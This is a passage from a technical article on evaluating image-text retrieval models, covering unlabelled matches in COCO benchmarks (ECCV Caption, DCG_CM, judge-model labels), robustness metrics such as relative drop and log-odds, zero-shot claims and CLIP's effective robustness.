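| BLIP, fine-tuned on COCO | 73.11 | 90.99 | 40.52 |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid), trained on COCO | 59.01 | 86.44 | 42.41 |
| VSRN, trained on COCO | 46.74 | 81.51 | 42.28 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.44 | 72.17 | 27.98 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.28 | 67.08 | 26.75 |
| PCME, trained on COCO | 38.03 | 74.79 | 37.11 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 leads PCME by 8.4 points on COCO 5K but trails it by 9.1 on mAP@R. Most of that deficit comes from text-to-image retrieval, where CLIP's mAP@R is 31.96% and PCME's is 47.97%. In image-to-text retrieval, CLIP trails by only 2.2 points.

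Both the labels and the metric contribute to the change. Recall@1 on ECCV Caption has a correlation of 0.65 with Recall@1 on COCO 5K and 0.74 with mAP@R on ECCV Caption. But more labels don't necessarily change the order of the models. Recall@1 ranks all 25 models in the same order with CrissCrossed Captions as with COCO 5K. Plausible Match R-Precision (PMRP), which applies R-Precision to the Plausible Match labels, correlates weakly with almost all the other measures, including ECCV mAP@R, where the correlation is 0.20.

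Training on COCO separates the models' mAP@R scores more sharply than size or age does. All five zero-shot models score below 30%, and every COCO-trained model except the oldest and simplest scores above 33%. ViLT appears in both groups, and fine-tuning it on COCO raises its Recall@1 on COCO 5K by 3.6 points, from 48.6% to 52.2%, but its mAP@R by 7.7 points, from 26.8% to 34.6%. COCO-trained models may rank COCO's images better overall, or they may score higher because they resemble the models that proposed the labels.

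### Matches that only other models would find

A match got into ECCV Caption only if one of the five models ranked it in the top five or if CrissCrossed Captions already had it. A picture that fits a caption still counts as wrong if it came from none of these sources. This is the main objection to the new ranking. Chun also led the work on PCME, one of the models that gain from the new ranking.

An appendix to the paper measures the bias by scoring all five models on only the labels that one model proposed. The table gives text-to-image Recall@1 in per cent, with half credit for a partial yes.

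| Labels used | Score of PVSE | Score of VSRN | Score of PCME | Score of ViLT | Score of CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by PVSE | 76.5 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| Proposed by VSRN | 63.6 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| Proposed by PCME | 67.6 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Proposed by ViLT | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 42.8 |
| Proposed by CLIP | 42.0 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
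| All labels | 76.6 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

Each model ranks first on the labels it proposed, although CLIP only ties with ViLT on CLIP's labels. CLIP ranks last on the labels proposed by the other models. A benchmark that used only one model to propose labels would mostly reward similarity to that model.

Chun and colleagues find that the bias shrinks as more models propose candidates. They measure bias as the average distance between the scores on a subset of the labels and the scores on all of them. This distance is 9.5 points when PVSE is the only proposer. The full set has zero bias by definition, so the measure can't detect a bias that all five models share. Some of the five are also more similar than others. Three come from the same COCO-trained family, and the correlation between PVSE's and PCME's rankings of their top results is 0.43, while CLIP's correlation with any of the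 other four is at most 0.12.

The table also suggests that the benchmark underrates CLIP and ViLT. A model's first result is always among its own top five, so its Recall@1 should be the same on its own labels as on all labels. The two scores agree to within 0.1 points for PVSE, VSRN and PCME, but with all labels CLIP's rises from 49.3% to 64.3% and ViLT's from 62.0% to 72.4%. Some of the first results from CLIP and ViLT must have been missing from the lists that workers saw for those models, though the paper gives no reason for this.

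The workers' raw verdicts support the same conclusion. They accepted 84.0% of the first-ranked results from CLIP ViT-B/32 and 85.5% of those from the retrained PCME that the project used to propose matches. Across the top five results, they accepted 74.0% for CLIP and 74.9% for PCME. The workers therefore found the two models' results about equally good, yet the retrained PCME scores 41.7% on mAP@R and CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 26.8%. A query has on average 8.5 images or 17.9 captions to find, so much of mAP@R depends on results below the fifth rank, where a match counts only if another source had proposed it. This may favor PCME, because two of the other proposing models are closely related to it and none is closely related to CLIP.

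In defence of the benchmark, Chun and colleagues note that only three of the five models that proposed candidate matches rank higher on mAP@R than on COCO Recall@1. This does little to answer the objection, because those three (PVSE, VSRN and PCME) were all trained on COCO. VSE∞ is stronger evidence, since it proposed no candidates and has the highest mAP@R of all, but it too was trained on COCO. The large number of unlabelled matches is well established because people confirmed them one by one, though CLIP's place far below PCME is much less certain.

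ECCV Caption is still in use, and Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) test a new method on it in *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching*. They note that it corrects only COCO's test set, so models trained on COCO still learn to treat many good matches as mismatches. Flickr30k has been relabelled less extensively. For *Revising Image-Text Retrieval via Multi-Modal Entailment* (2022), seven graduate students judged 1,000 image-text pairs from Flickr30k and 1,000 from COCO.

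### A metric that lets the model grade itself

Hendriksen and colleagues tried to give credit for unlabelled matches without collecting any labels. Their metric, DCG_CM, adapts discounted cumulative gain, a standard score in document search that gives each result a grade and counts lower ranks for less:

DCG_CM = Σᵢ₌₁ᵖ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1)

Here p is the number of results scored. The grade rel(i) is 1 for a labelled match, and for any other result it is the cosine similarity between the query and result vectors. The table gives their text-to-image scores on COCO.

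| Model | Recall@1, per cent | DCG_CM |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 22.93 | 1.60 |
| AltCLIP | 22.47 | 1.61 |
| CLIP | 16.15 | 1.66 |
| GroupViT | 8.29 | 1.41 |

CLIP ranks third of four models on Recall@1 but first on DCG_CM. On Flickr30k, CLIP and ALIGN tie with a DCG_CM of 1.70, although CLIP's Recall@1 is 19.30% and ALIGN's is 35.56%.

This could mean that CLIP returns better unlabelled images, but DCG_CM can't show whether it does, because it treats the same cosine similarity that the model uses to rank images as evidence that they are relevant. A wrong image ranked first therefore adds more to the score when the model gives it a higher similarity.

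The score also depends on how high a model's similarities are overall. Suppose a model finds no labelled match in its top ten and gives all ten results a similarity of 0.30. The ten discounts add up to 4.54, so it scores 0.30 × 4.54 = 1.36. A second model ranks the labelled match first and gives the other nine results a similarity of 0.10. It scores 1 + 0.10 × 3.54 = 1.35, slightly less than the first model, even though it found the right image. Recall is unaffected by the overall level, because adding the same amount to all of a model's similarities leaves its ranking unchanged.

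It isn't entirely clear which models' similarities Hendriksen and colleagues used. Their definition uses the encoders under test, while an appendix describes a separate relevance estimator that uses CLIP-based models. A shared estimator would at least put all the models on one scale. But if that estimator were the CLIP model under test, CLIP would have ranked the gallery by the same similarities later used to score its ranking, and no other ranking could score higher on unlabelled results.

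The effect is weaker in image-to-text retrieval, where up to five labelled captions can each receive a full point. For this task, DCG_CM ranks the four models in the same order as Recall@1 on both COCO and Flickr30k.

### Judged results for models of 2025 and 2026

A safer way to credit unlabelled matches is to have a judge other than the model being tested check them. For *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) collected the top ten results of six models for 100 captions and 100 images from COCO's 2017 validation set. The galleries held 5,000 images and 24,789 captions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged every result. The table gives the percentage of queries with a correct first result, by COCO's labels and by o3's. The margins of error are five to ten percentage points.

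| Model | Text-to-image, COCO labels | Text-to-image, o3 | Image-to-text, COCO labels | Image-to-text, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 42 | 63 | 57 | 74 |
| BLIP-2, without its reranking step | 22 | 40 | 39 | 67 |
| FLAVA | 58 | 68 | 49 | 66 |
| SigLIP 2 base | 65 | 76 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adapted on COCO | 44 | 60 | 51 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B | 61 | 74 | 69 | 93 |

Every score rises by at least ten points under o3's labels, so COCO's labels still considerably understate how well current models perform. The ranking hardly changes, since only one pair of adjacent models swaps places in each direction, and with 100 queries neither swap means much. The gaps between models change more. In image-to-text retrieval, Qwen3-VL-Embedding leads SigLIP 2 by two points on COCO's labels and by 15 on o3's. These results suggest that Recall@1 on COCO ranks models fairly well, even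 though it is a poor measure of how often they are right.

The o3 labels also contain errors. On 709 COCO pairs that a human expert also judged, o3 agreed with the expert on 88.8%. But it missed about a third of the pairs the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 17% of the pairs o3 accepted. A second collection, SVO-Probes, has human labels. It pairs captions with images that show a particular subject, verb and object. People judged the models' first results correct for 54% to 90% of queries, while the benchmark counted them correct for only 6% to 21%.

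Beňová and colleagues also quantify the objection to ECCV Caption. If nobody had judged the results that only one model found, the share of that model's first results counted as correct would fall by 6 to 23 percentage points. A new model tested on an old set of judged results is in this position. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which searches 201,624 fashion images and uses Gemma-4-31B as its only judge, has the same weakness. A future model gets no credit for good images outside the judged pool until someone adds its results and runs the judge again.

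*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests captions that contain a negation, such as a request for a scene without a certain object. A multimodal language model judges whatever each system retrieves from 25,000 images, rather than only a fixed pool chosen in advance. No good result goes unjudged, but the scores depend entirely on that model's judgments.

Benchmarks vary greatly in how many correct matches they leave unlabelled. For document-page retrieval, *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025) reports false-negative rates of 86.9% and 77.8% for two existing benchmarks and 31.9% for its own. These rates appear to be shares of the results counted as errors. In *MRMR* (2025), annotators looked for related queries and shared the matching documents between those queries. A human audit found that only 2.5% to 3.3% of the top-ranked documents were unlabelled matches.

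### Effects on measured robustness

Unlabelled matches can distort the measured drop in a score as well as the score itself. Suppose a model's first result fits the caption for 80 of 100 clean captions and is the labelled image for 40 of them. After someone adds typing errors, the first result fits 76 captions and is the labelled image for 30. In relative terms, Recall@1 has dropped by 25%, but the share of suitable results has dropped by only 5%, because the model has mostly switched from the labelled image to another that also fits. A typing error can also raise Recall@1 if it moves the model from an unlabelled match to the labelled one.

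The measured gain from a change in search method can depend on the labels used to score it. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) tests a method that compares the query with each candidate image's other human captions as well as with the image, using half of the COCO test images. With an OpenCLIP encoder, the method raised text-to-image Recall@1 by 10.2 points on COCO's labels, 10.2 on CrissCrossed Captions and 7.8 on ECCV Caption, and raised ECCV mAP@R by 6.3. With a SigLIP encoder, the gains were 4.9, 5.0, 3.1 and 2.6 points, in the same order. The method helped on every set of labels, but mAP@R rose by little more than half as much as COCO's Recall@1.

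## Measuring a drop: relative, absolute and error-based

A robustness test gives each model two scores, a clean score on the unchanged test set and a shifted score on the changed one. There are several ways to compare them, and the choice can decide which of two models counts as more robust. Papers don't always specify which comparison they use. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines a drop in accuracy as a difference that is either "absolute or percentage". If the clean accuracy is 80%, a "20% drop" could therefore leave 60% if it is absolute or 64% if it is relative.

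### Five measures

In the formulas below, c is the clean score, s is the shifted score, and M is the highest possible score, which is 100 for recall and 600 for RSUM.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | (c − s) / c | What share of its clean score does the model lose? | A loss matters in proportion to what the model had, and zero means no skill |
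| Absolute drop | c − s | How many points does the model lose? | A point is worth the same at every level |
| Error growth | (M − s) / (M − c) | By what factor do the errors multiply? | Every point short of the maximum is a real error |
| Fall in log-odds | ln[c / (M − c)] − ln[s / (M − s)] | How much do the odds of success shrink? | The same shift divides the odds of equally robust models by the same factor |
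| Shifted score | s | How well does the model do on the changed data? | The changed data resemble what the model will meet in use |

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, use the relative drop for retrieval and call it the MultiModal Impact score (MMI). They also report MMI for image generation, where a lower score is better, so MMI there measures the growth of an error.

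The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures. A fall from 90% to 80% cuts the odds from 9 to 4, and a fall from 60% to 50% cuts them from 1.5 to 1.0. Both are absolute drops of ten points, but the log-odds fall by 0.81 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. The fall in log-odds reflects both lost successes and added failures. It equals ln(c/s), where c and s are the success rates before and after the drop, plus the logarithm of the factor by which the error rate grows.

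The same name can refer to different formulas in different papers. In *RobustFormer* (2024), "relative robustness" is one minus the relative drop. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020), it is the number of points that a change in training adds to a model's accuracy on shifted data.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) defines "relative corruption error" as the total increase in a classifier's error across five severities of a corruption, divided by the same total for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Since a ten-point rise in error is a ten-point fall in accuracy, this is the classifier's absolute drop in accuracy divided by AlexNet's. By this measure, robustness seemed to decline from AlexNet to ResNet, a later network.

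### CLIP and BLIP on perturbed COCO images

Qiu and colleagues applied 17 kinds of image perturbation to COCO and averaged the resulting RSUMs. Zero-shot CLIP fell from 394.5 to 350.3, and BLIP, fine-tuned on COCO, fell from 516.6 to 458.7. The last column of the table gives the shifted RSUM at which BLIP would have tied with CLIP on each measure.

| Measure | CLIP | BLIP | BLIP's shifted RSUM for a tie |
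|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | 11.2% | 11.2% | 458.7 |
| Absolute drop | 44.2 | 57.9 | 472.4 |
| Error growth | 1.22-fold | 1.69-fold | 498.7 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.31 | 0.65 | 491.4 |
| Shifted score | 350.3 | 458.7 | 350.3 |

The two models have the same relative drop, each keeping about 89% of its clean RSUM. BLIP has the larger absolute drop, losing an average of 9.7 points across the six recall figures, while CLIP loses 7.4. BLIP's errors also grow by a larger factor, which matters to someone who planned around its clean error rate. The odds of a successful retrieval fall by 48% for BLIP and 27% for CLIP. Because the relative drops are equal, that whole difference comes from error growth.

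BLIP is still a better choice than CLIP for a collection like COCO with blurred or noisy images. The relevant measure for that choice is the score on perturbed images, and BLIP's average there is 64 points above even CLIP's score on clean images.

The exact tie in relative drop is probably due to a misprint. BLIP's 17 published scores average 457.3 instead of 458.7, which would make its relative drop 11.5%. The other conclusions stay the same.

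Error growth is also the measure most sensitive to unlabelled matches, because a strong model has few errors to divide by. Suppose such matches accounted for 40 of the points by which each model falls short of a perfect score, on both clean and shifted data. BLIP's real errors would then grow 2.33-fold instead of 1.69-fold, while CLIP's would grow 1.27-fold instead of 1.22-fold.

### Drops at different K

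An appendix by Qiu and colleagues lists Recall@1, @5 and @10 for every image perturbation, but not for clean images. As a substitute for CLIP's clean scores, the table uses its recall on captions rewritten in the active voice, a change that leaves its RSUM within 1.0 of the clean value. For BLIP, it uses recall on captions with inserted punctuation, which leaves RSUM within 0.8. The shifted scores are averages over the 17 image perturbations.

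| Direction | K | CLIP, clean | CLIP, shifted | CLIP, relative drop | BLIP, clean | BLIP, shifted | BLIP, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text | 1 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 20% | 81.8 | 66.9 | 18% |
| Image-to-text | 5 | 80.3 | 69.9 | 13% | 95.4 | 85.2 | 11% |
| Image-to-text | 10 | 87.9 | 78.8 | 10% | 97.8 | 90.0 | 8% |
| Text-to-image | 1 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 10% | 63.9 | 53.8 | 16% |
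| Text-to-image | 5 | 60.8 | 56.4 | 7% | 85.6 | 77.0 | 10% |
| Text-to-image | 10 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 6% | 91.3 | 84.3 | 8% |

For both models and in both retrieval directions, the relative drop in Recall@K is about twice as large at K = 1 as at K = 10. A model whose Recall@10 drops by 10% may therefore be more fragile than one whose Recall@1 drops by 15%.

At every K, BLIP has the smaller relative drop in image-to-text retrieval and CLIP has the smaller one in text-to-image retrieval. The two models nearly tie on RSUM because these differences offset each other. The text-to-image gap at K = 1 is too wide for the substitute clean scores to explain, but the image-to-text gap at K = 1 is narrower and less certain.

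When the two directions are averaged, which model has the smaller drop depends on K. CLIP has the smaller drop at K = 1 (16.4% against 17.2%), but BLIP has the smaller one at K = 5 (10.3% against 10.5%) and K = 10 (7.8% against 8.2%). These margins are too small to mean much, given the substitute scores.

RSUM understates losses at the first rank because a right answer that slips from first to second place still counts in four of its six figures. If a perturbation moves all of a perfect model's right answers from first to second place, Recall@1 falls from 100% to zero in both directions, but RSUM falls only from 600 to 400, a relative drop of 33%.

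The relative drop in RSUM is an average of the six relative drops in recall, each weighted by its clean score. Recall@1 always has the lowest clean score in its direction, so the two Recall@1 figures carry only 24% of the weight for CLIP and 28% for BLIP, rather than a third. For a search tool that shows one picture, the drop in text-to-image Recall@1 is the relevant number.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

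For one model on one test set, averaging the shifted scores and then computing the relative drop gives the same result as computing a relative drop for each perturbation and averaging those, because every drop is divided by the same clean score.

When clean scores differ across datasets, the average of the relative drops can differ from the relative drop in the average score. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 72% on one dataset and from 10% to 5% on another. The relative drops are 10% and 50%, which average 30%, but the average score falls from 45% to 38.5%, a relative drop of only 14%. The first method weights the datasets equally, so the five-point loss on the low-scoring dataset dominates the result, while the second weights them by clean score, which gives the high-scoring dataset more influence.

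Researchers face the same choice when they average over models. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) measures how harmful a corruption is by adding up the drops of all models and dividing by the sum of their clean accuracies. This gives accurate models more weight than averaging each model's relative drop would.

An average can also hide a severe failure. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, cuts RSUM on COCO by 44% for BLIP and 25% for CLIP, leaving BLIP slightly behind (291.6 against 294.6). Under each of the other 16 perturbations, BLIP scores higher than CLIP does on clean data. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) therefore reports the largest drop across 133 corrupted settings, along with the share of settings in which a model loses more than 10% of its clean accuracy.

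A drop is also a net figure. If a model answers 60 of 100 queries correctly before a perturbation and 54 after it, it may have lost six correct answers and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 14. The relative drop is 10% either way, but the results are much less stable in the second case. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning about images, reports the relative drop and separately examines the items that a model got right at first and wrong after the corruption.

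### Floor effects and correction for chance

Absolute drop favors models that score close to chance. A model with a clean Recall@1 of 5% can lose at most five points, while BLIP loses more than that in both retrieval directions. Relative drop removes this advantage but becomes erratic at low scores. With 1,000 queries, a model with a Recall@1 of 1% succeeds on ten, and losing three of those by chance is a relative drop of 30%.

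Very strong perturbations cause the opposite problem. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests object detectors on degraded images, warns that accuracy can fall almost to zero at the highest severities. Every model's relative drop then approaches 100%, so the measure no longer shows which model is more robust.

Where chance is well above zero, the relative drop also understates the damage. A corrected version measures the loss against the part of the clean score that lies above the chance score g:

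corrected drop = (c − s) / (c − g)

Qiu and colleagues tested ALBEF, an older image-text model, on NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two images. Image perturbations lowered its accuracy from 82.55% to 52.04%, a relative drop of 37%. But guessing gives about 50%, so even a model reduced to guessing would show a relative drop of only 39%. The corrected drop, which counts only accuracy above the guessing level, is 94%.

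A loss that large is a reason to check the experiment. ALBEF scores between 50% and 53% under every image perturbation, however mild. Inserting punctuation into the sentences also lowers its score to 51.6%, although the same change barely affects its retrieval scores. A fault in the test setup is a more likely explanation than extreme fragility.

Correcting for chance barely changes the result for large galleries. A random ranking of the COCO test set would have an RSUM of about 0.6, so correcting for it leaves CLIP's drop at 11.2%. The correction would matter more for Dutta and Kanungo's galleries of 25, where chance is 4% at K = 1.

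Saxena and colleagues apply a current version of the correction to models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Their floor is the model's score with the image removed, which may be above chance because some questions can be answered from the text alone. Google's Gemma 3 loses about 2.8 points on average on one of their tests and 2.6 on the other. Those losses are 6% and 24%, respectively, of what the image contributed to the score.

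Dividing by a small number makes small changes look large here too. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the image adds only 7.1 points on the second test. Corrupted images raise its accuracy by an average of about half a point, or fewer than three questions out of 532, but the corrected measure turns this into a drop of −6.8%.

### Is the most robust model the one whose score falls least?

The case for ranking models by how far their scores fall has four premises:

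1. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up under a shift.
2. A high shifted score may come entirely from high skill on clean data, so it doesn't show robustness by itself.
3. Comparing each model with its own clean score removes the effect of skill.
4. The less a score falls, the better the performance has held up.

It follows that the most robust model is the one whose score falls least. Taori and colleagues support the second premise with a made-up example, in which one model's score falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores slightly higher on the shifted data, but they would call the first more robust. Qiu and colleagues cite this example to support the relative drop, but it supports the absolute drop, error growth and fall in log-odds equally well, because the first model has the smaller value on each.

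A system that ranks COCO at random has an RSUM of about 0.6 on both clean and blurred images. Its relative drop, absolute drop and fall in log-odds are all zero, and its errors don't grow, so by the argument above, it is perfectly robust. The fourth premise fails because a score can stay level even when there is no performance to maintain. A defender could consistently accept this result by defining robustness as insensitivity to change, but robustness in that sense is no reason to prefer a model.

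Milder versions of the problem occur among real models. Of the seven model versions that Qiu and colleagues tested on perturbed COCO images, zero-shot CLIP ties for the smallest published relative drop but has the lowest shifted score. Fine-tuning CLIP on COCO raises its clean RSUM from 394.5 to 420.5 and its average shifted RSUM from 350.3 to 358.5, but it also increases the relative drop from 11.2% to 14.7%.

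Building clean accuracy into the formula doesn't necessarily help. *CHAOS* (2025), a test of models that read charts, proposes a score that is meant to reward both clean accuracy and a small drop. With accuracies written as fractions, the score for one level of perturbation is

R = 1 − (1 − s) / [(s/c)² + 1/c]

The paper gives 1.0 as the score of a model with no drop, but under its formula a model whose accuracy stays at 0.8 scores 0.91 and one that stays at 0.5 scores 0.83. For very low accuracies, 1/c becomes so large that R rises back towards 1. With RSUM divided by 600 as the accuracy, BLIP would score 0.88, CLIP 0.82 and the random ranking 0.999.

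As a simpler safeguard, Taori and colleagues check whether a change in training raises a model's score on shifted data. They use this check alongside effective robustness, which compares the model's shifted score with the score predicted from its result on clean data. A change that lowers both the clean and shifted scores has no benefit, even if the gap between them narrows.

Defenders of the relative drop can reply that it is meant to measure only sensitivity, and that people should use the clean score to judge skill. The visual question answering benchmark uses the relative drop because it "decouples the base performance" from the evaluation, and *Robust Onion* describes one minus the relative drop as independent of absolute performance. On this view, a system that ranks at random is insensitive and has no skill.

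The reply works if a shift removes the same proportion of every model's successes. Suppose a storage fault blanks out one gallery image in ten at random. A model that found the right image for 80% of captions will now find it for about 72%, and a model at 40% will fall to about 36%. Both relative drops are 10%, which correctly describes equal damage to two models with different accuracy.

Blur need not remove successes in proportion to the clean score, because it mostly affects queries for which the right image only narrowly outranked another. The recall figures above show this within a single model. CLIP's rankings are the same at K = 1 and K = 10, so its sensitivity to blur and noise is the same too, but its relative drop in image-to-text retrieval falls from 20% at K = 1 to 10% at K = 10, where the clean score is higher. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the dependence on K, because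 BLIP's fall in image-to-text log-odds doubles from 0.80 at K = 1 to 1.60 at K = 10.

*Robust Onion* also reports a linear relationship between its detectors' accuracy and their relative robustness. More accurate detectors may really be less sensitive, or the formula may fail to separate sensitivity from accuracy. The correlation alone can't show which. Relative drops are therefore most informative when the models have similar clean scores and are compared at the same K and in the same retrieval direction, because differences in accuracy can then explain little of the difference in their drops.

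## Training data, zero-shot claims and effective robustness

Comparing the drops of two models with different clean scores requires an estimate of how far an ordinary model would fall from each score. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues developed for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, provides one. It is easy to identify an in-distribution test for those classifiers, meaning one whose images come from the same source as the training images. Researchers have not agreed on such a test for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. COCO may resemble much of that training data or very little of it, and the data may also contain sketches or blurred photographs like those in a "shifted" test.

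### Three senses of zero-shot

Zero-shot usually means only that the model was not fine-tuned on the test dataset. A reader may take it to mean that the dataset was also absent from pre-training, or that the model had never trained on anything similar. The table applies all three senses to three models.

| Model and test | Fine-tuned on the test dataset? | Test dataset in pre-training? | Similar data in training? |
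|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLM before fine-tuning, on COCO | No | Yes, without the test images | Yes |
| ALBEF, on Flickr30k | No | Not among the listed sources | Yes, including fine-tuning on COCO |
| CLIP, on COCO or Flickr30k | No | Unknown | Almost certainly |

X-VLM learns to match captions with whole images and phrases with regions of an image. Its smaller pre-training set, described in *Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-Training* (Zeng, Zhang and Li, 2021), has 4.0 million images, including about 110,000 from COCO. Those are under 3% of the images, but their 550,000 captions are about 11% of the total. Zeng and colleagues removed every image that also appears in the validation or test set of a later task. They also removed Flickr30k images by matching web addresses, because COCO's photographs come from Flickr too and the collections overlap. X-VLM therefore shouldn't have seen the test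 photographs, but it was trained on many images and captions like COCO's, which matters when a study compares it with CLIP on COCO.

Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, pre-trained ALBEF on COCO and three other sources. For "zero-shot" retrieval on Flickr30k, they used a version also fine-tuned on COCO. The label is accurate in the usual sense, but COCO is about as similar to Flickr30k as any other dataset is.

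Two results in the same table can therefore be zero-shot in different senses. CLIP's developers compared it on Flickr30k with UNITER, an earlier model whose pre-training data included COCO. The two tied at 68.7% on text-to-image Recall@1, and CLIP led on image-to-text, 88.0% to 83.6%. CLIP is not known to have been trained on COCO's captions, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

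Other models reuse UNITER's pre-training data or build on CLIP. According to *VLUE* (2022), a benchmark for image-text models, METER used the same pre-training data as UNITER. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, so any overlap in CLIP's training data carries over to METER.

A test dataset can also influence training indirectly, as COCO did through the network used to select DFN's training data. *BLIP* (2022) describes a model whose training set includes captions written by one network and excludes captions that another classified as noisy. A list of the image sources alone would not show what data those two networks were trained on.

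### CLIP's own overlap analysis

CLIP's developers looked for near-duplicates of test images in its training data. They trained a separate network to recognise an image after cropping, resizing, compression or a change of colour. For each of 35 datasets, they inspected the closest matches by hand and set a similarity threshold. They then compared CLIP's accuracy on the full test set with its accuracy on the images that had no match above the threshold.

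The median overlap with CLIP's training data was 2.2% of the test images, and nine datasets had none. Overlap changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of bird species where 12.1% of the images had a match. A gain of that size implies that CLIP was about five points more accurate on the matched images than on the rest. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, the overlap was 21.5% but the gain was only 0.2 points. CLIP's developers found that the text attached to the duplicates often didn't mention the location.

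The same reasoning suggests that duplicate photographs alone would do little to raise retrieval scores. Some COCO and Flickr30k photographs may well be in CLIP's training data, 3.7% of which comes from a large Flickr collection. But a photograph from Flickr would normally come with its owner's title or description, while paid annotators wrote the test captions. The analysis measured classification and compared only images, so it doesn't rule out that some test captions were also in the training data.

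The developers acknowledge that they could not check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images. Images with matches may also be easier or harder than those without. In one video dataset, many of the images flagged as duplicates were black transition frames, on which accuracy was about 20 points lower.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) conclude instead, from their own analysis in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, that overlap between training and test data may explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Even a perfect search for duplicates could not rule out that the robustness comes from training on similar images, because a model can learn to recognise sketches from other sketches without seeing the ones in the test.

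### How to compute effective robustness

The calculation needs a clean test, a shifted test and a group of reference models. It has five steps:

1. Measure each reference model's accuracy on both tests.
2. Convert every accuracy x to log-odds, logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)].
3. Fit a straight line to the results, with clean log-odds on the horizontal axis and shifted log-odds on the vertical axis.
4. Find the point on the line for the new model's clean score, and convert it back to an accuracy.
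5. Subtract this expected accuracy from the new model's actual shifted accuracy.

In symbols, if w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of logit, then

effective robustness = s − expit[w · logit(c) + b]

where c and s are the clean and shifted scores, written as fractions.

Suppose one reference model falls from 60% on clean data to 48% on shifted data, and another falls from 80% to 68%. On a logit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.42. For a new model with a clean score of 70%, the line predicts a shifted score of 57.3%. If the model scores 65% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 7.7 points. A real analysis would use dozens of reference models, which would also show whether a straight line fits.

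Unlike the relative drop, this method doesn't assume that equally robust models lose equal shares of their clean scores. But a model can still improve its effective robustness by becoming less accurate on both tests. If the reference model that falls from 80% to 68% gave random answers to a quarter of the questions, it would score about 60% on the clean test and 51% on the shifted one. The line gives 48% for a clean score of 60%, so the damaged model gains three points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues' separate check on the shifted score would detect this.

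### CLIP's ImageNet result of 2021

CLIP's developers based their claim of robustness on natural distribution shifts, which are new collections of unmodified images. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best CLIP model, for the same model with a classifier trained on ImageNet, and for ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The ResNet-101 figures are as Wang and colleagues list them.

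| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, adapted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | 75.3 |

ResNet-101 and zero-shot CLIP have the same ImageNet accuracy, so their robustness can be compared without a fitted line. CLIP does better on all five shifted tests, by more than 30 points on four of them. ImageNet-A exaggerates the gap because its images were chosen from those that ResNet-50, a network similar to ResNet-101, had misclassified.

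Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and also improved it on ImageNetV2, but lowered it on the other four distribution-shift test sets. The gain was largely specific to how ImageNet's images were collected.

CLIP's advantage depends on the kind of shift. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models were on average 11.8% less robust than standard classifiers with the same architecture under synthetic changes and deliberate attacks.

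### Captions, training method or training images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have produced its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

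To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images with the recovered text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most of the shifted tests, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy for a given ImageNet accuracy, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised the CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

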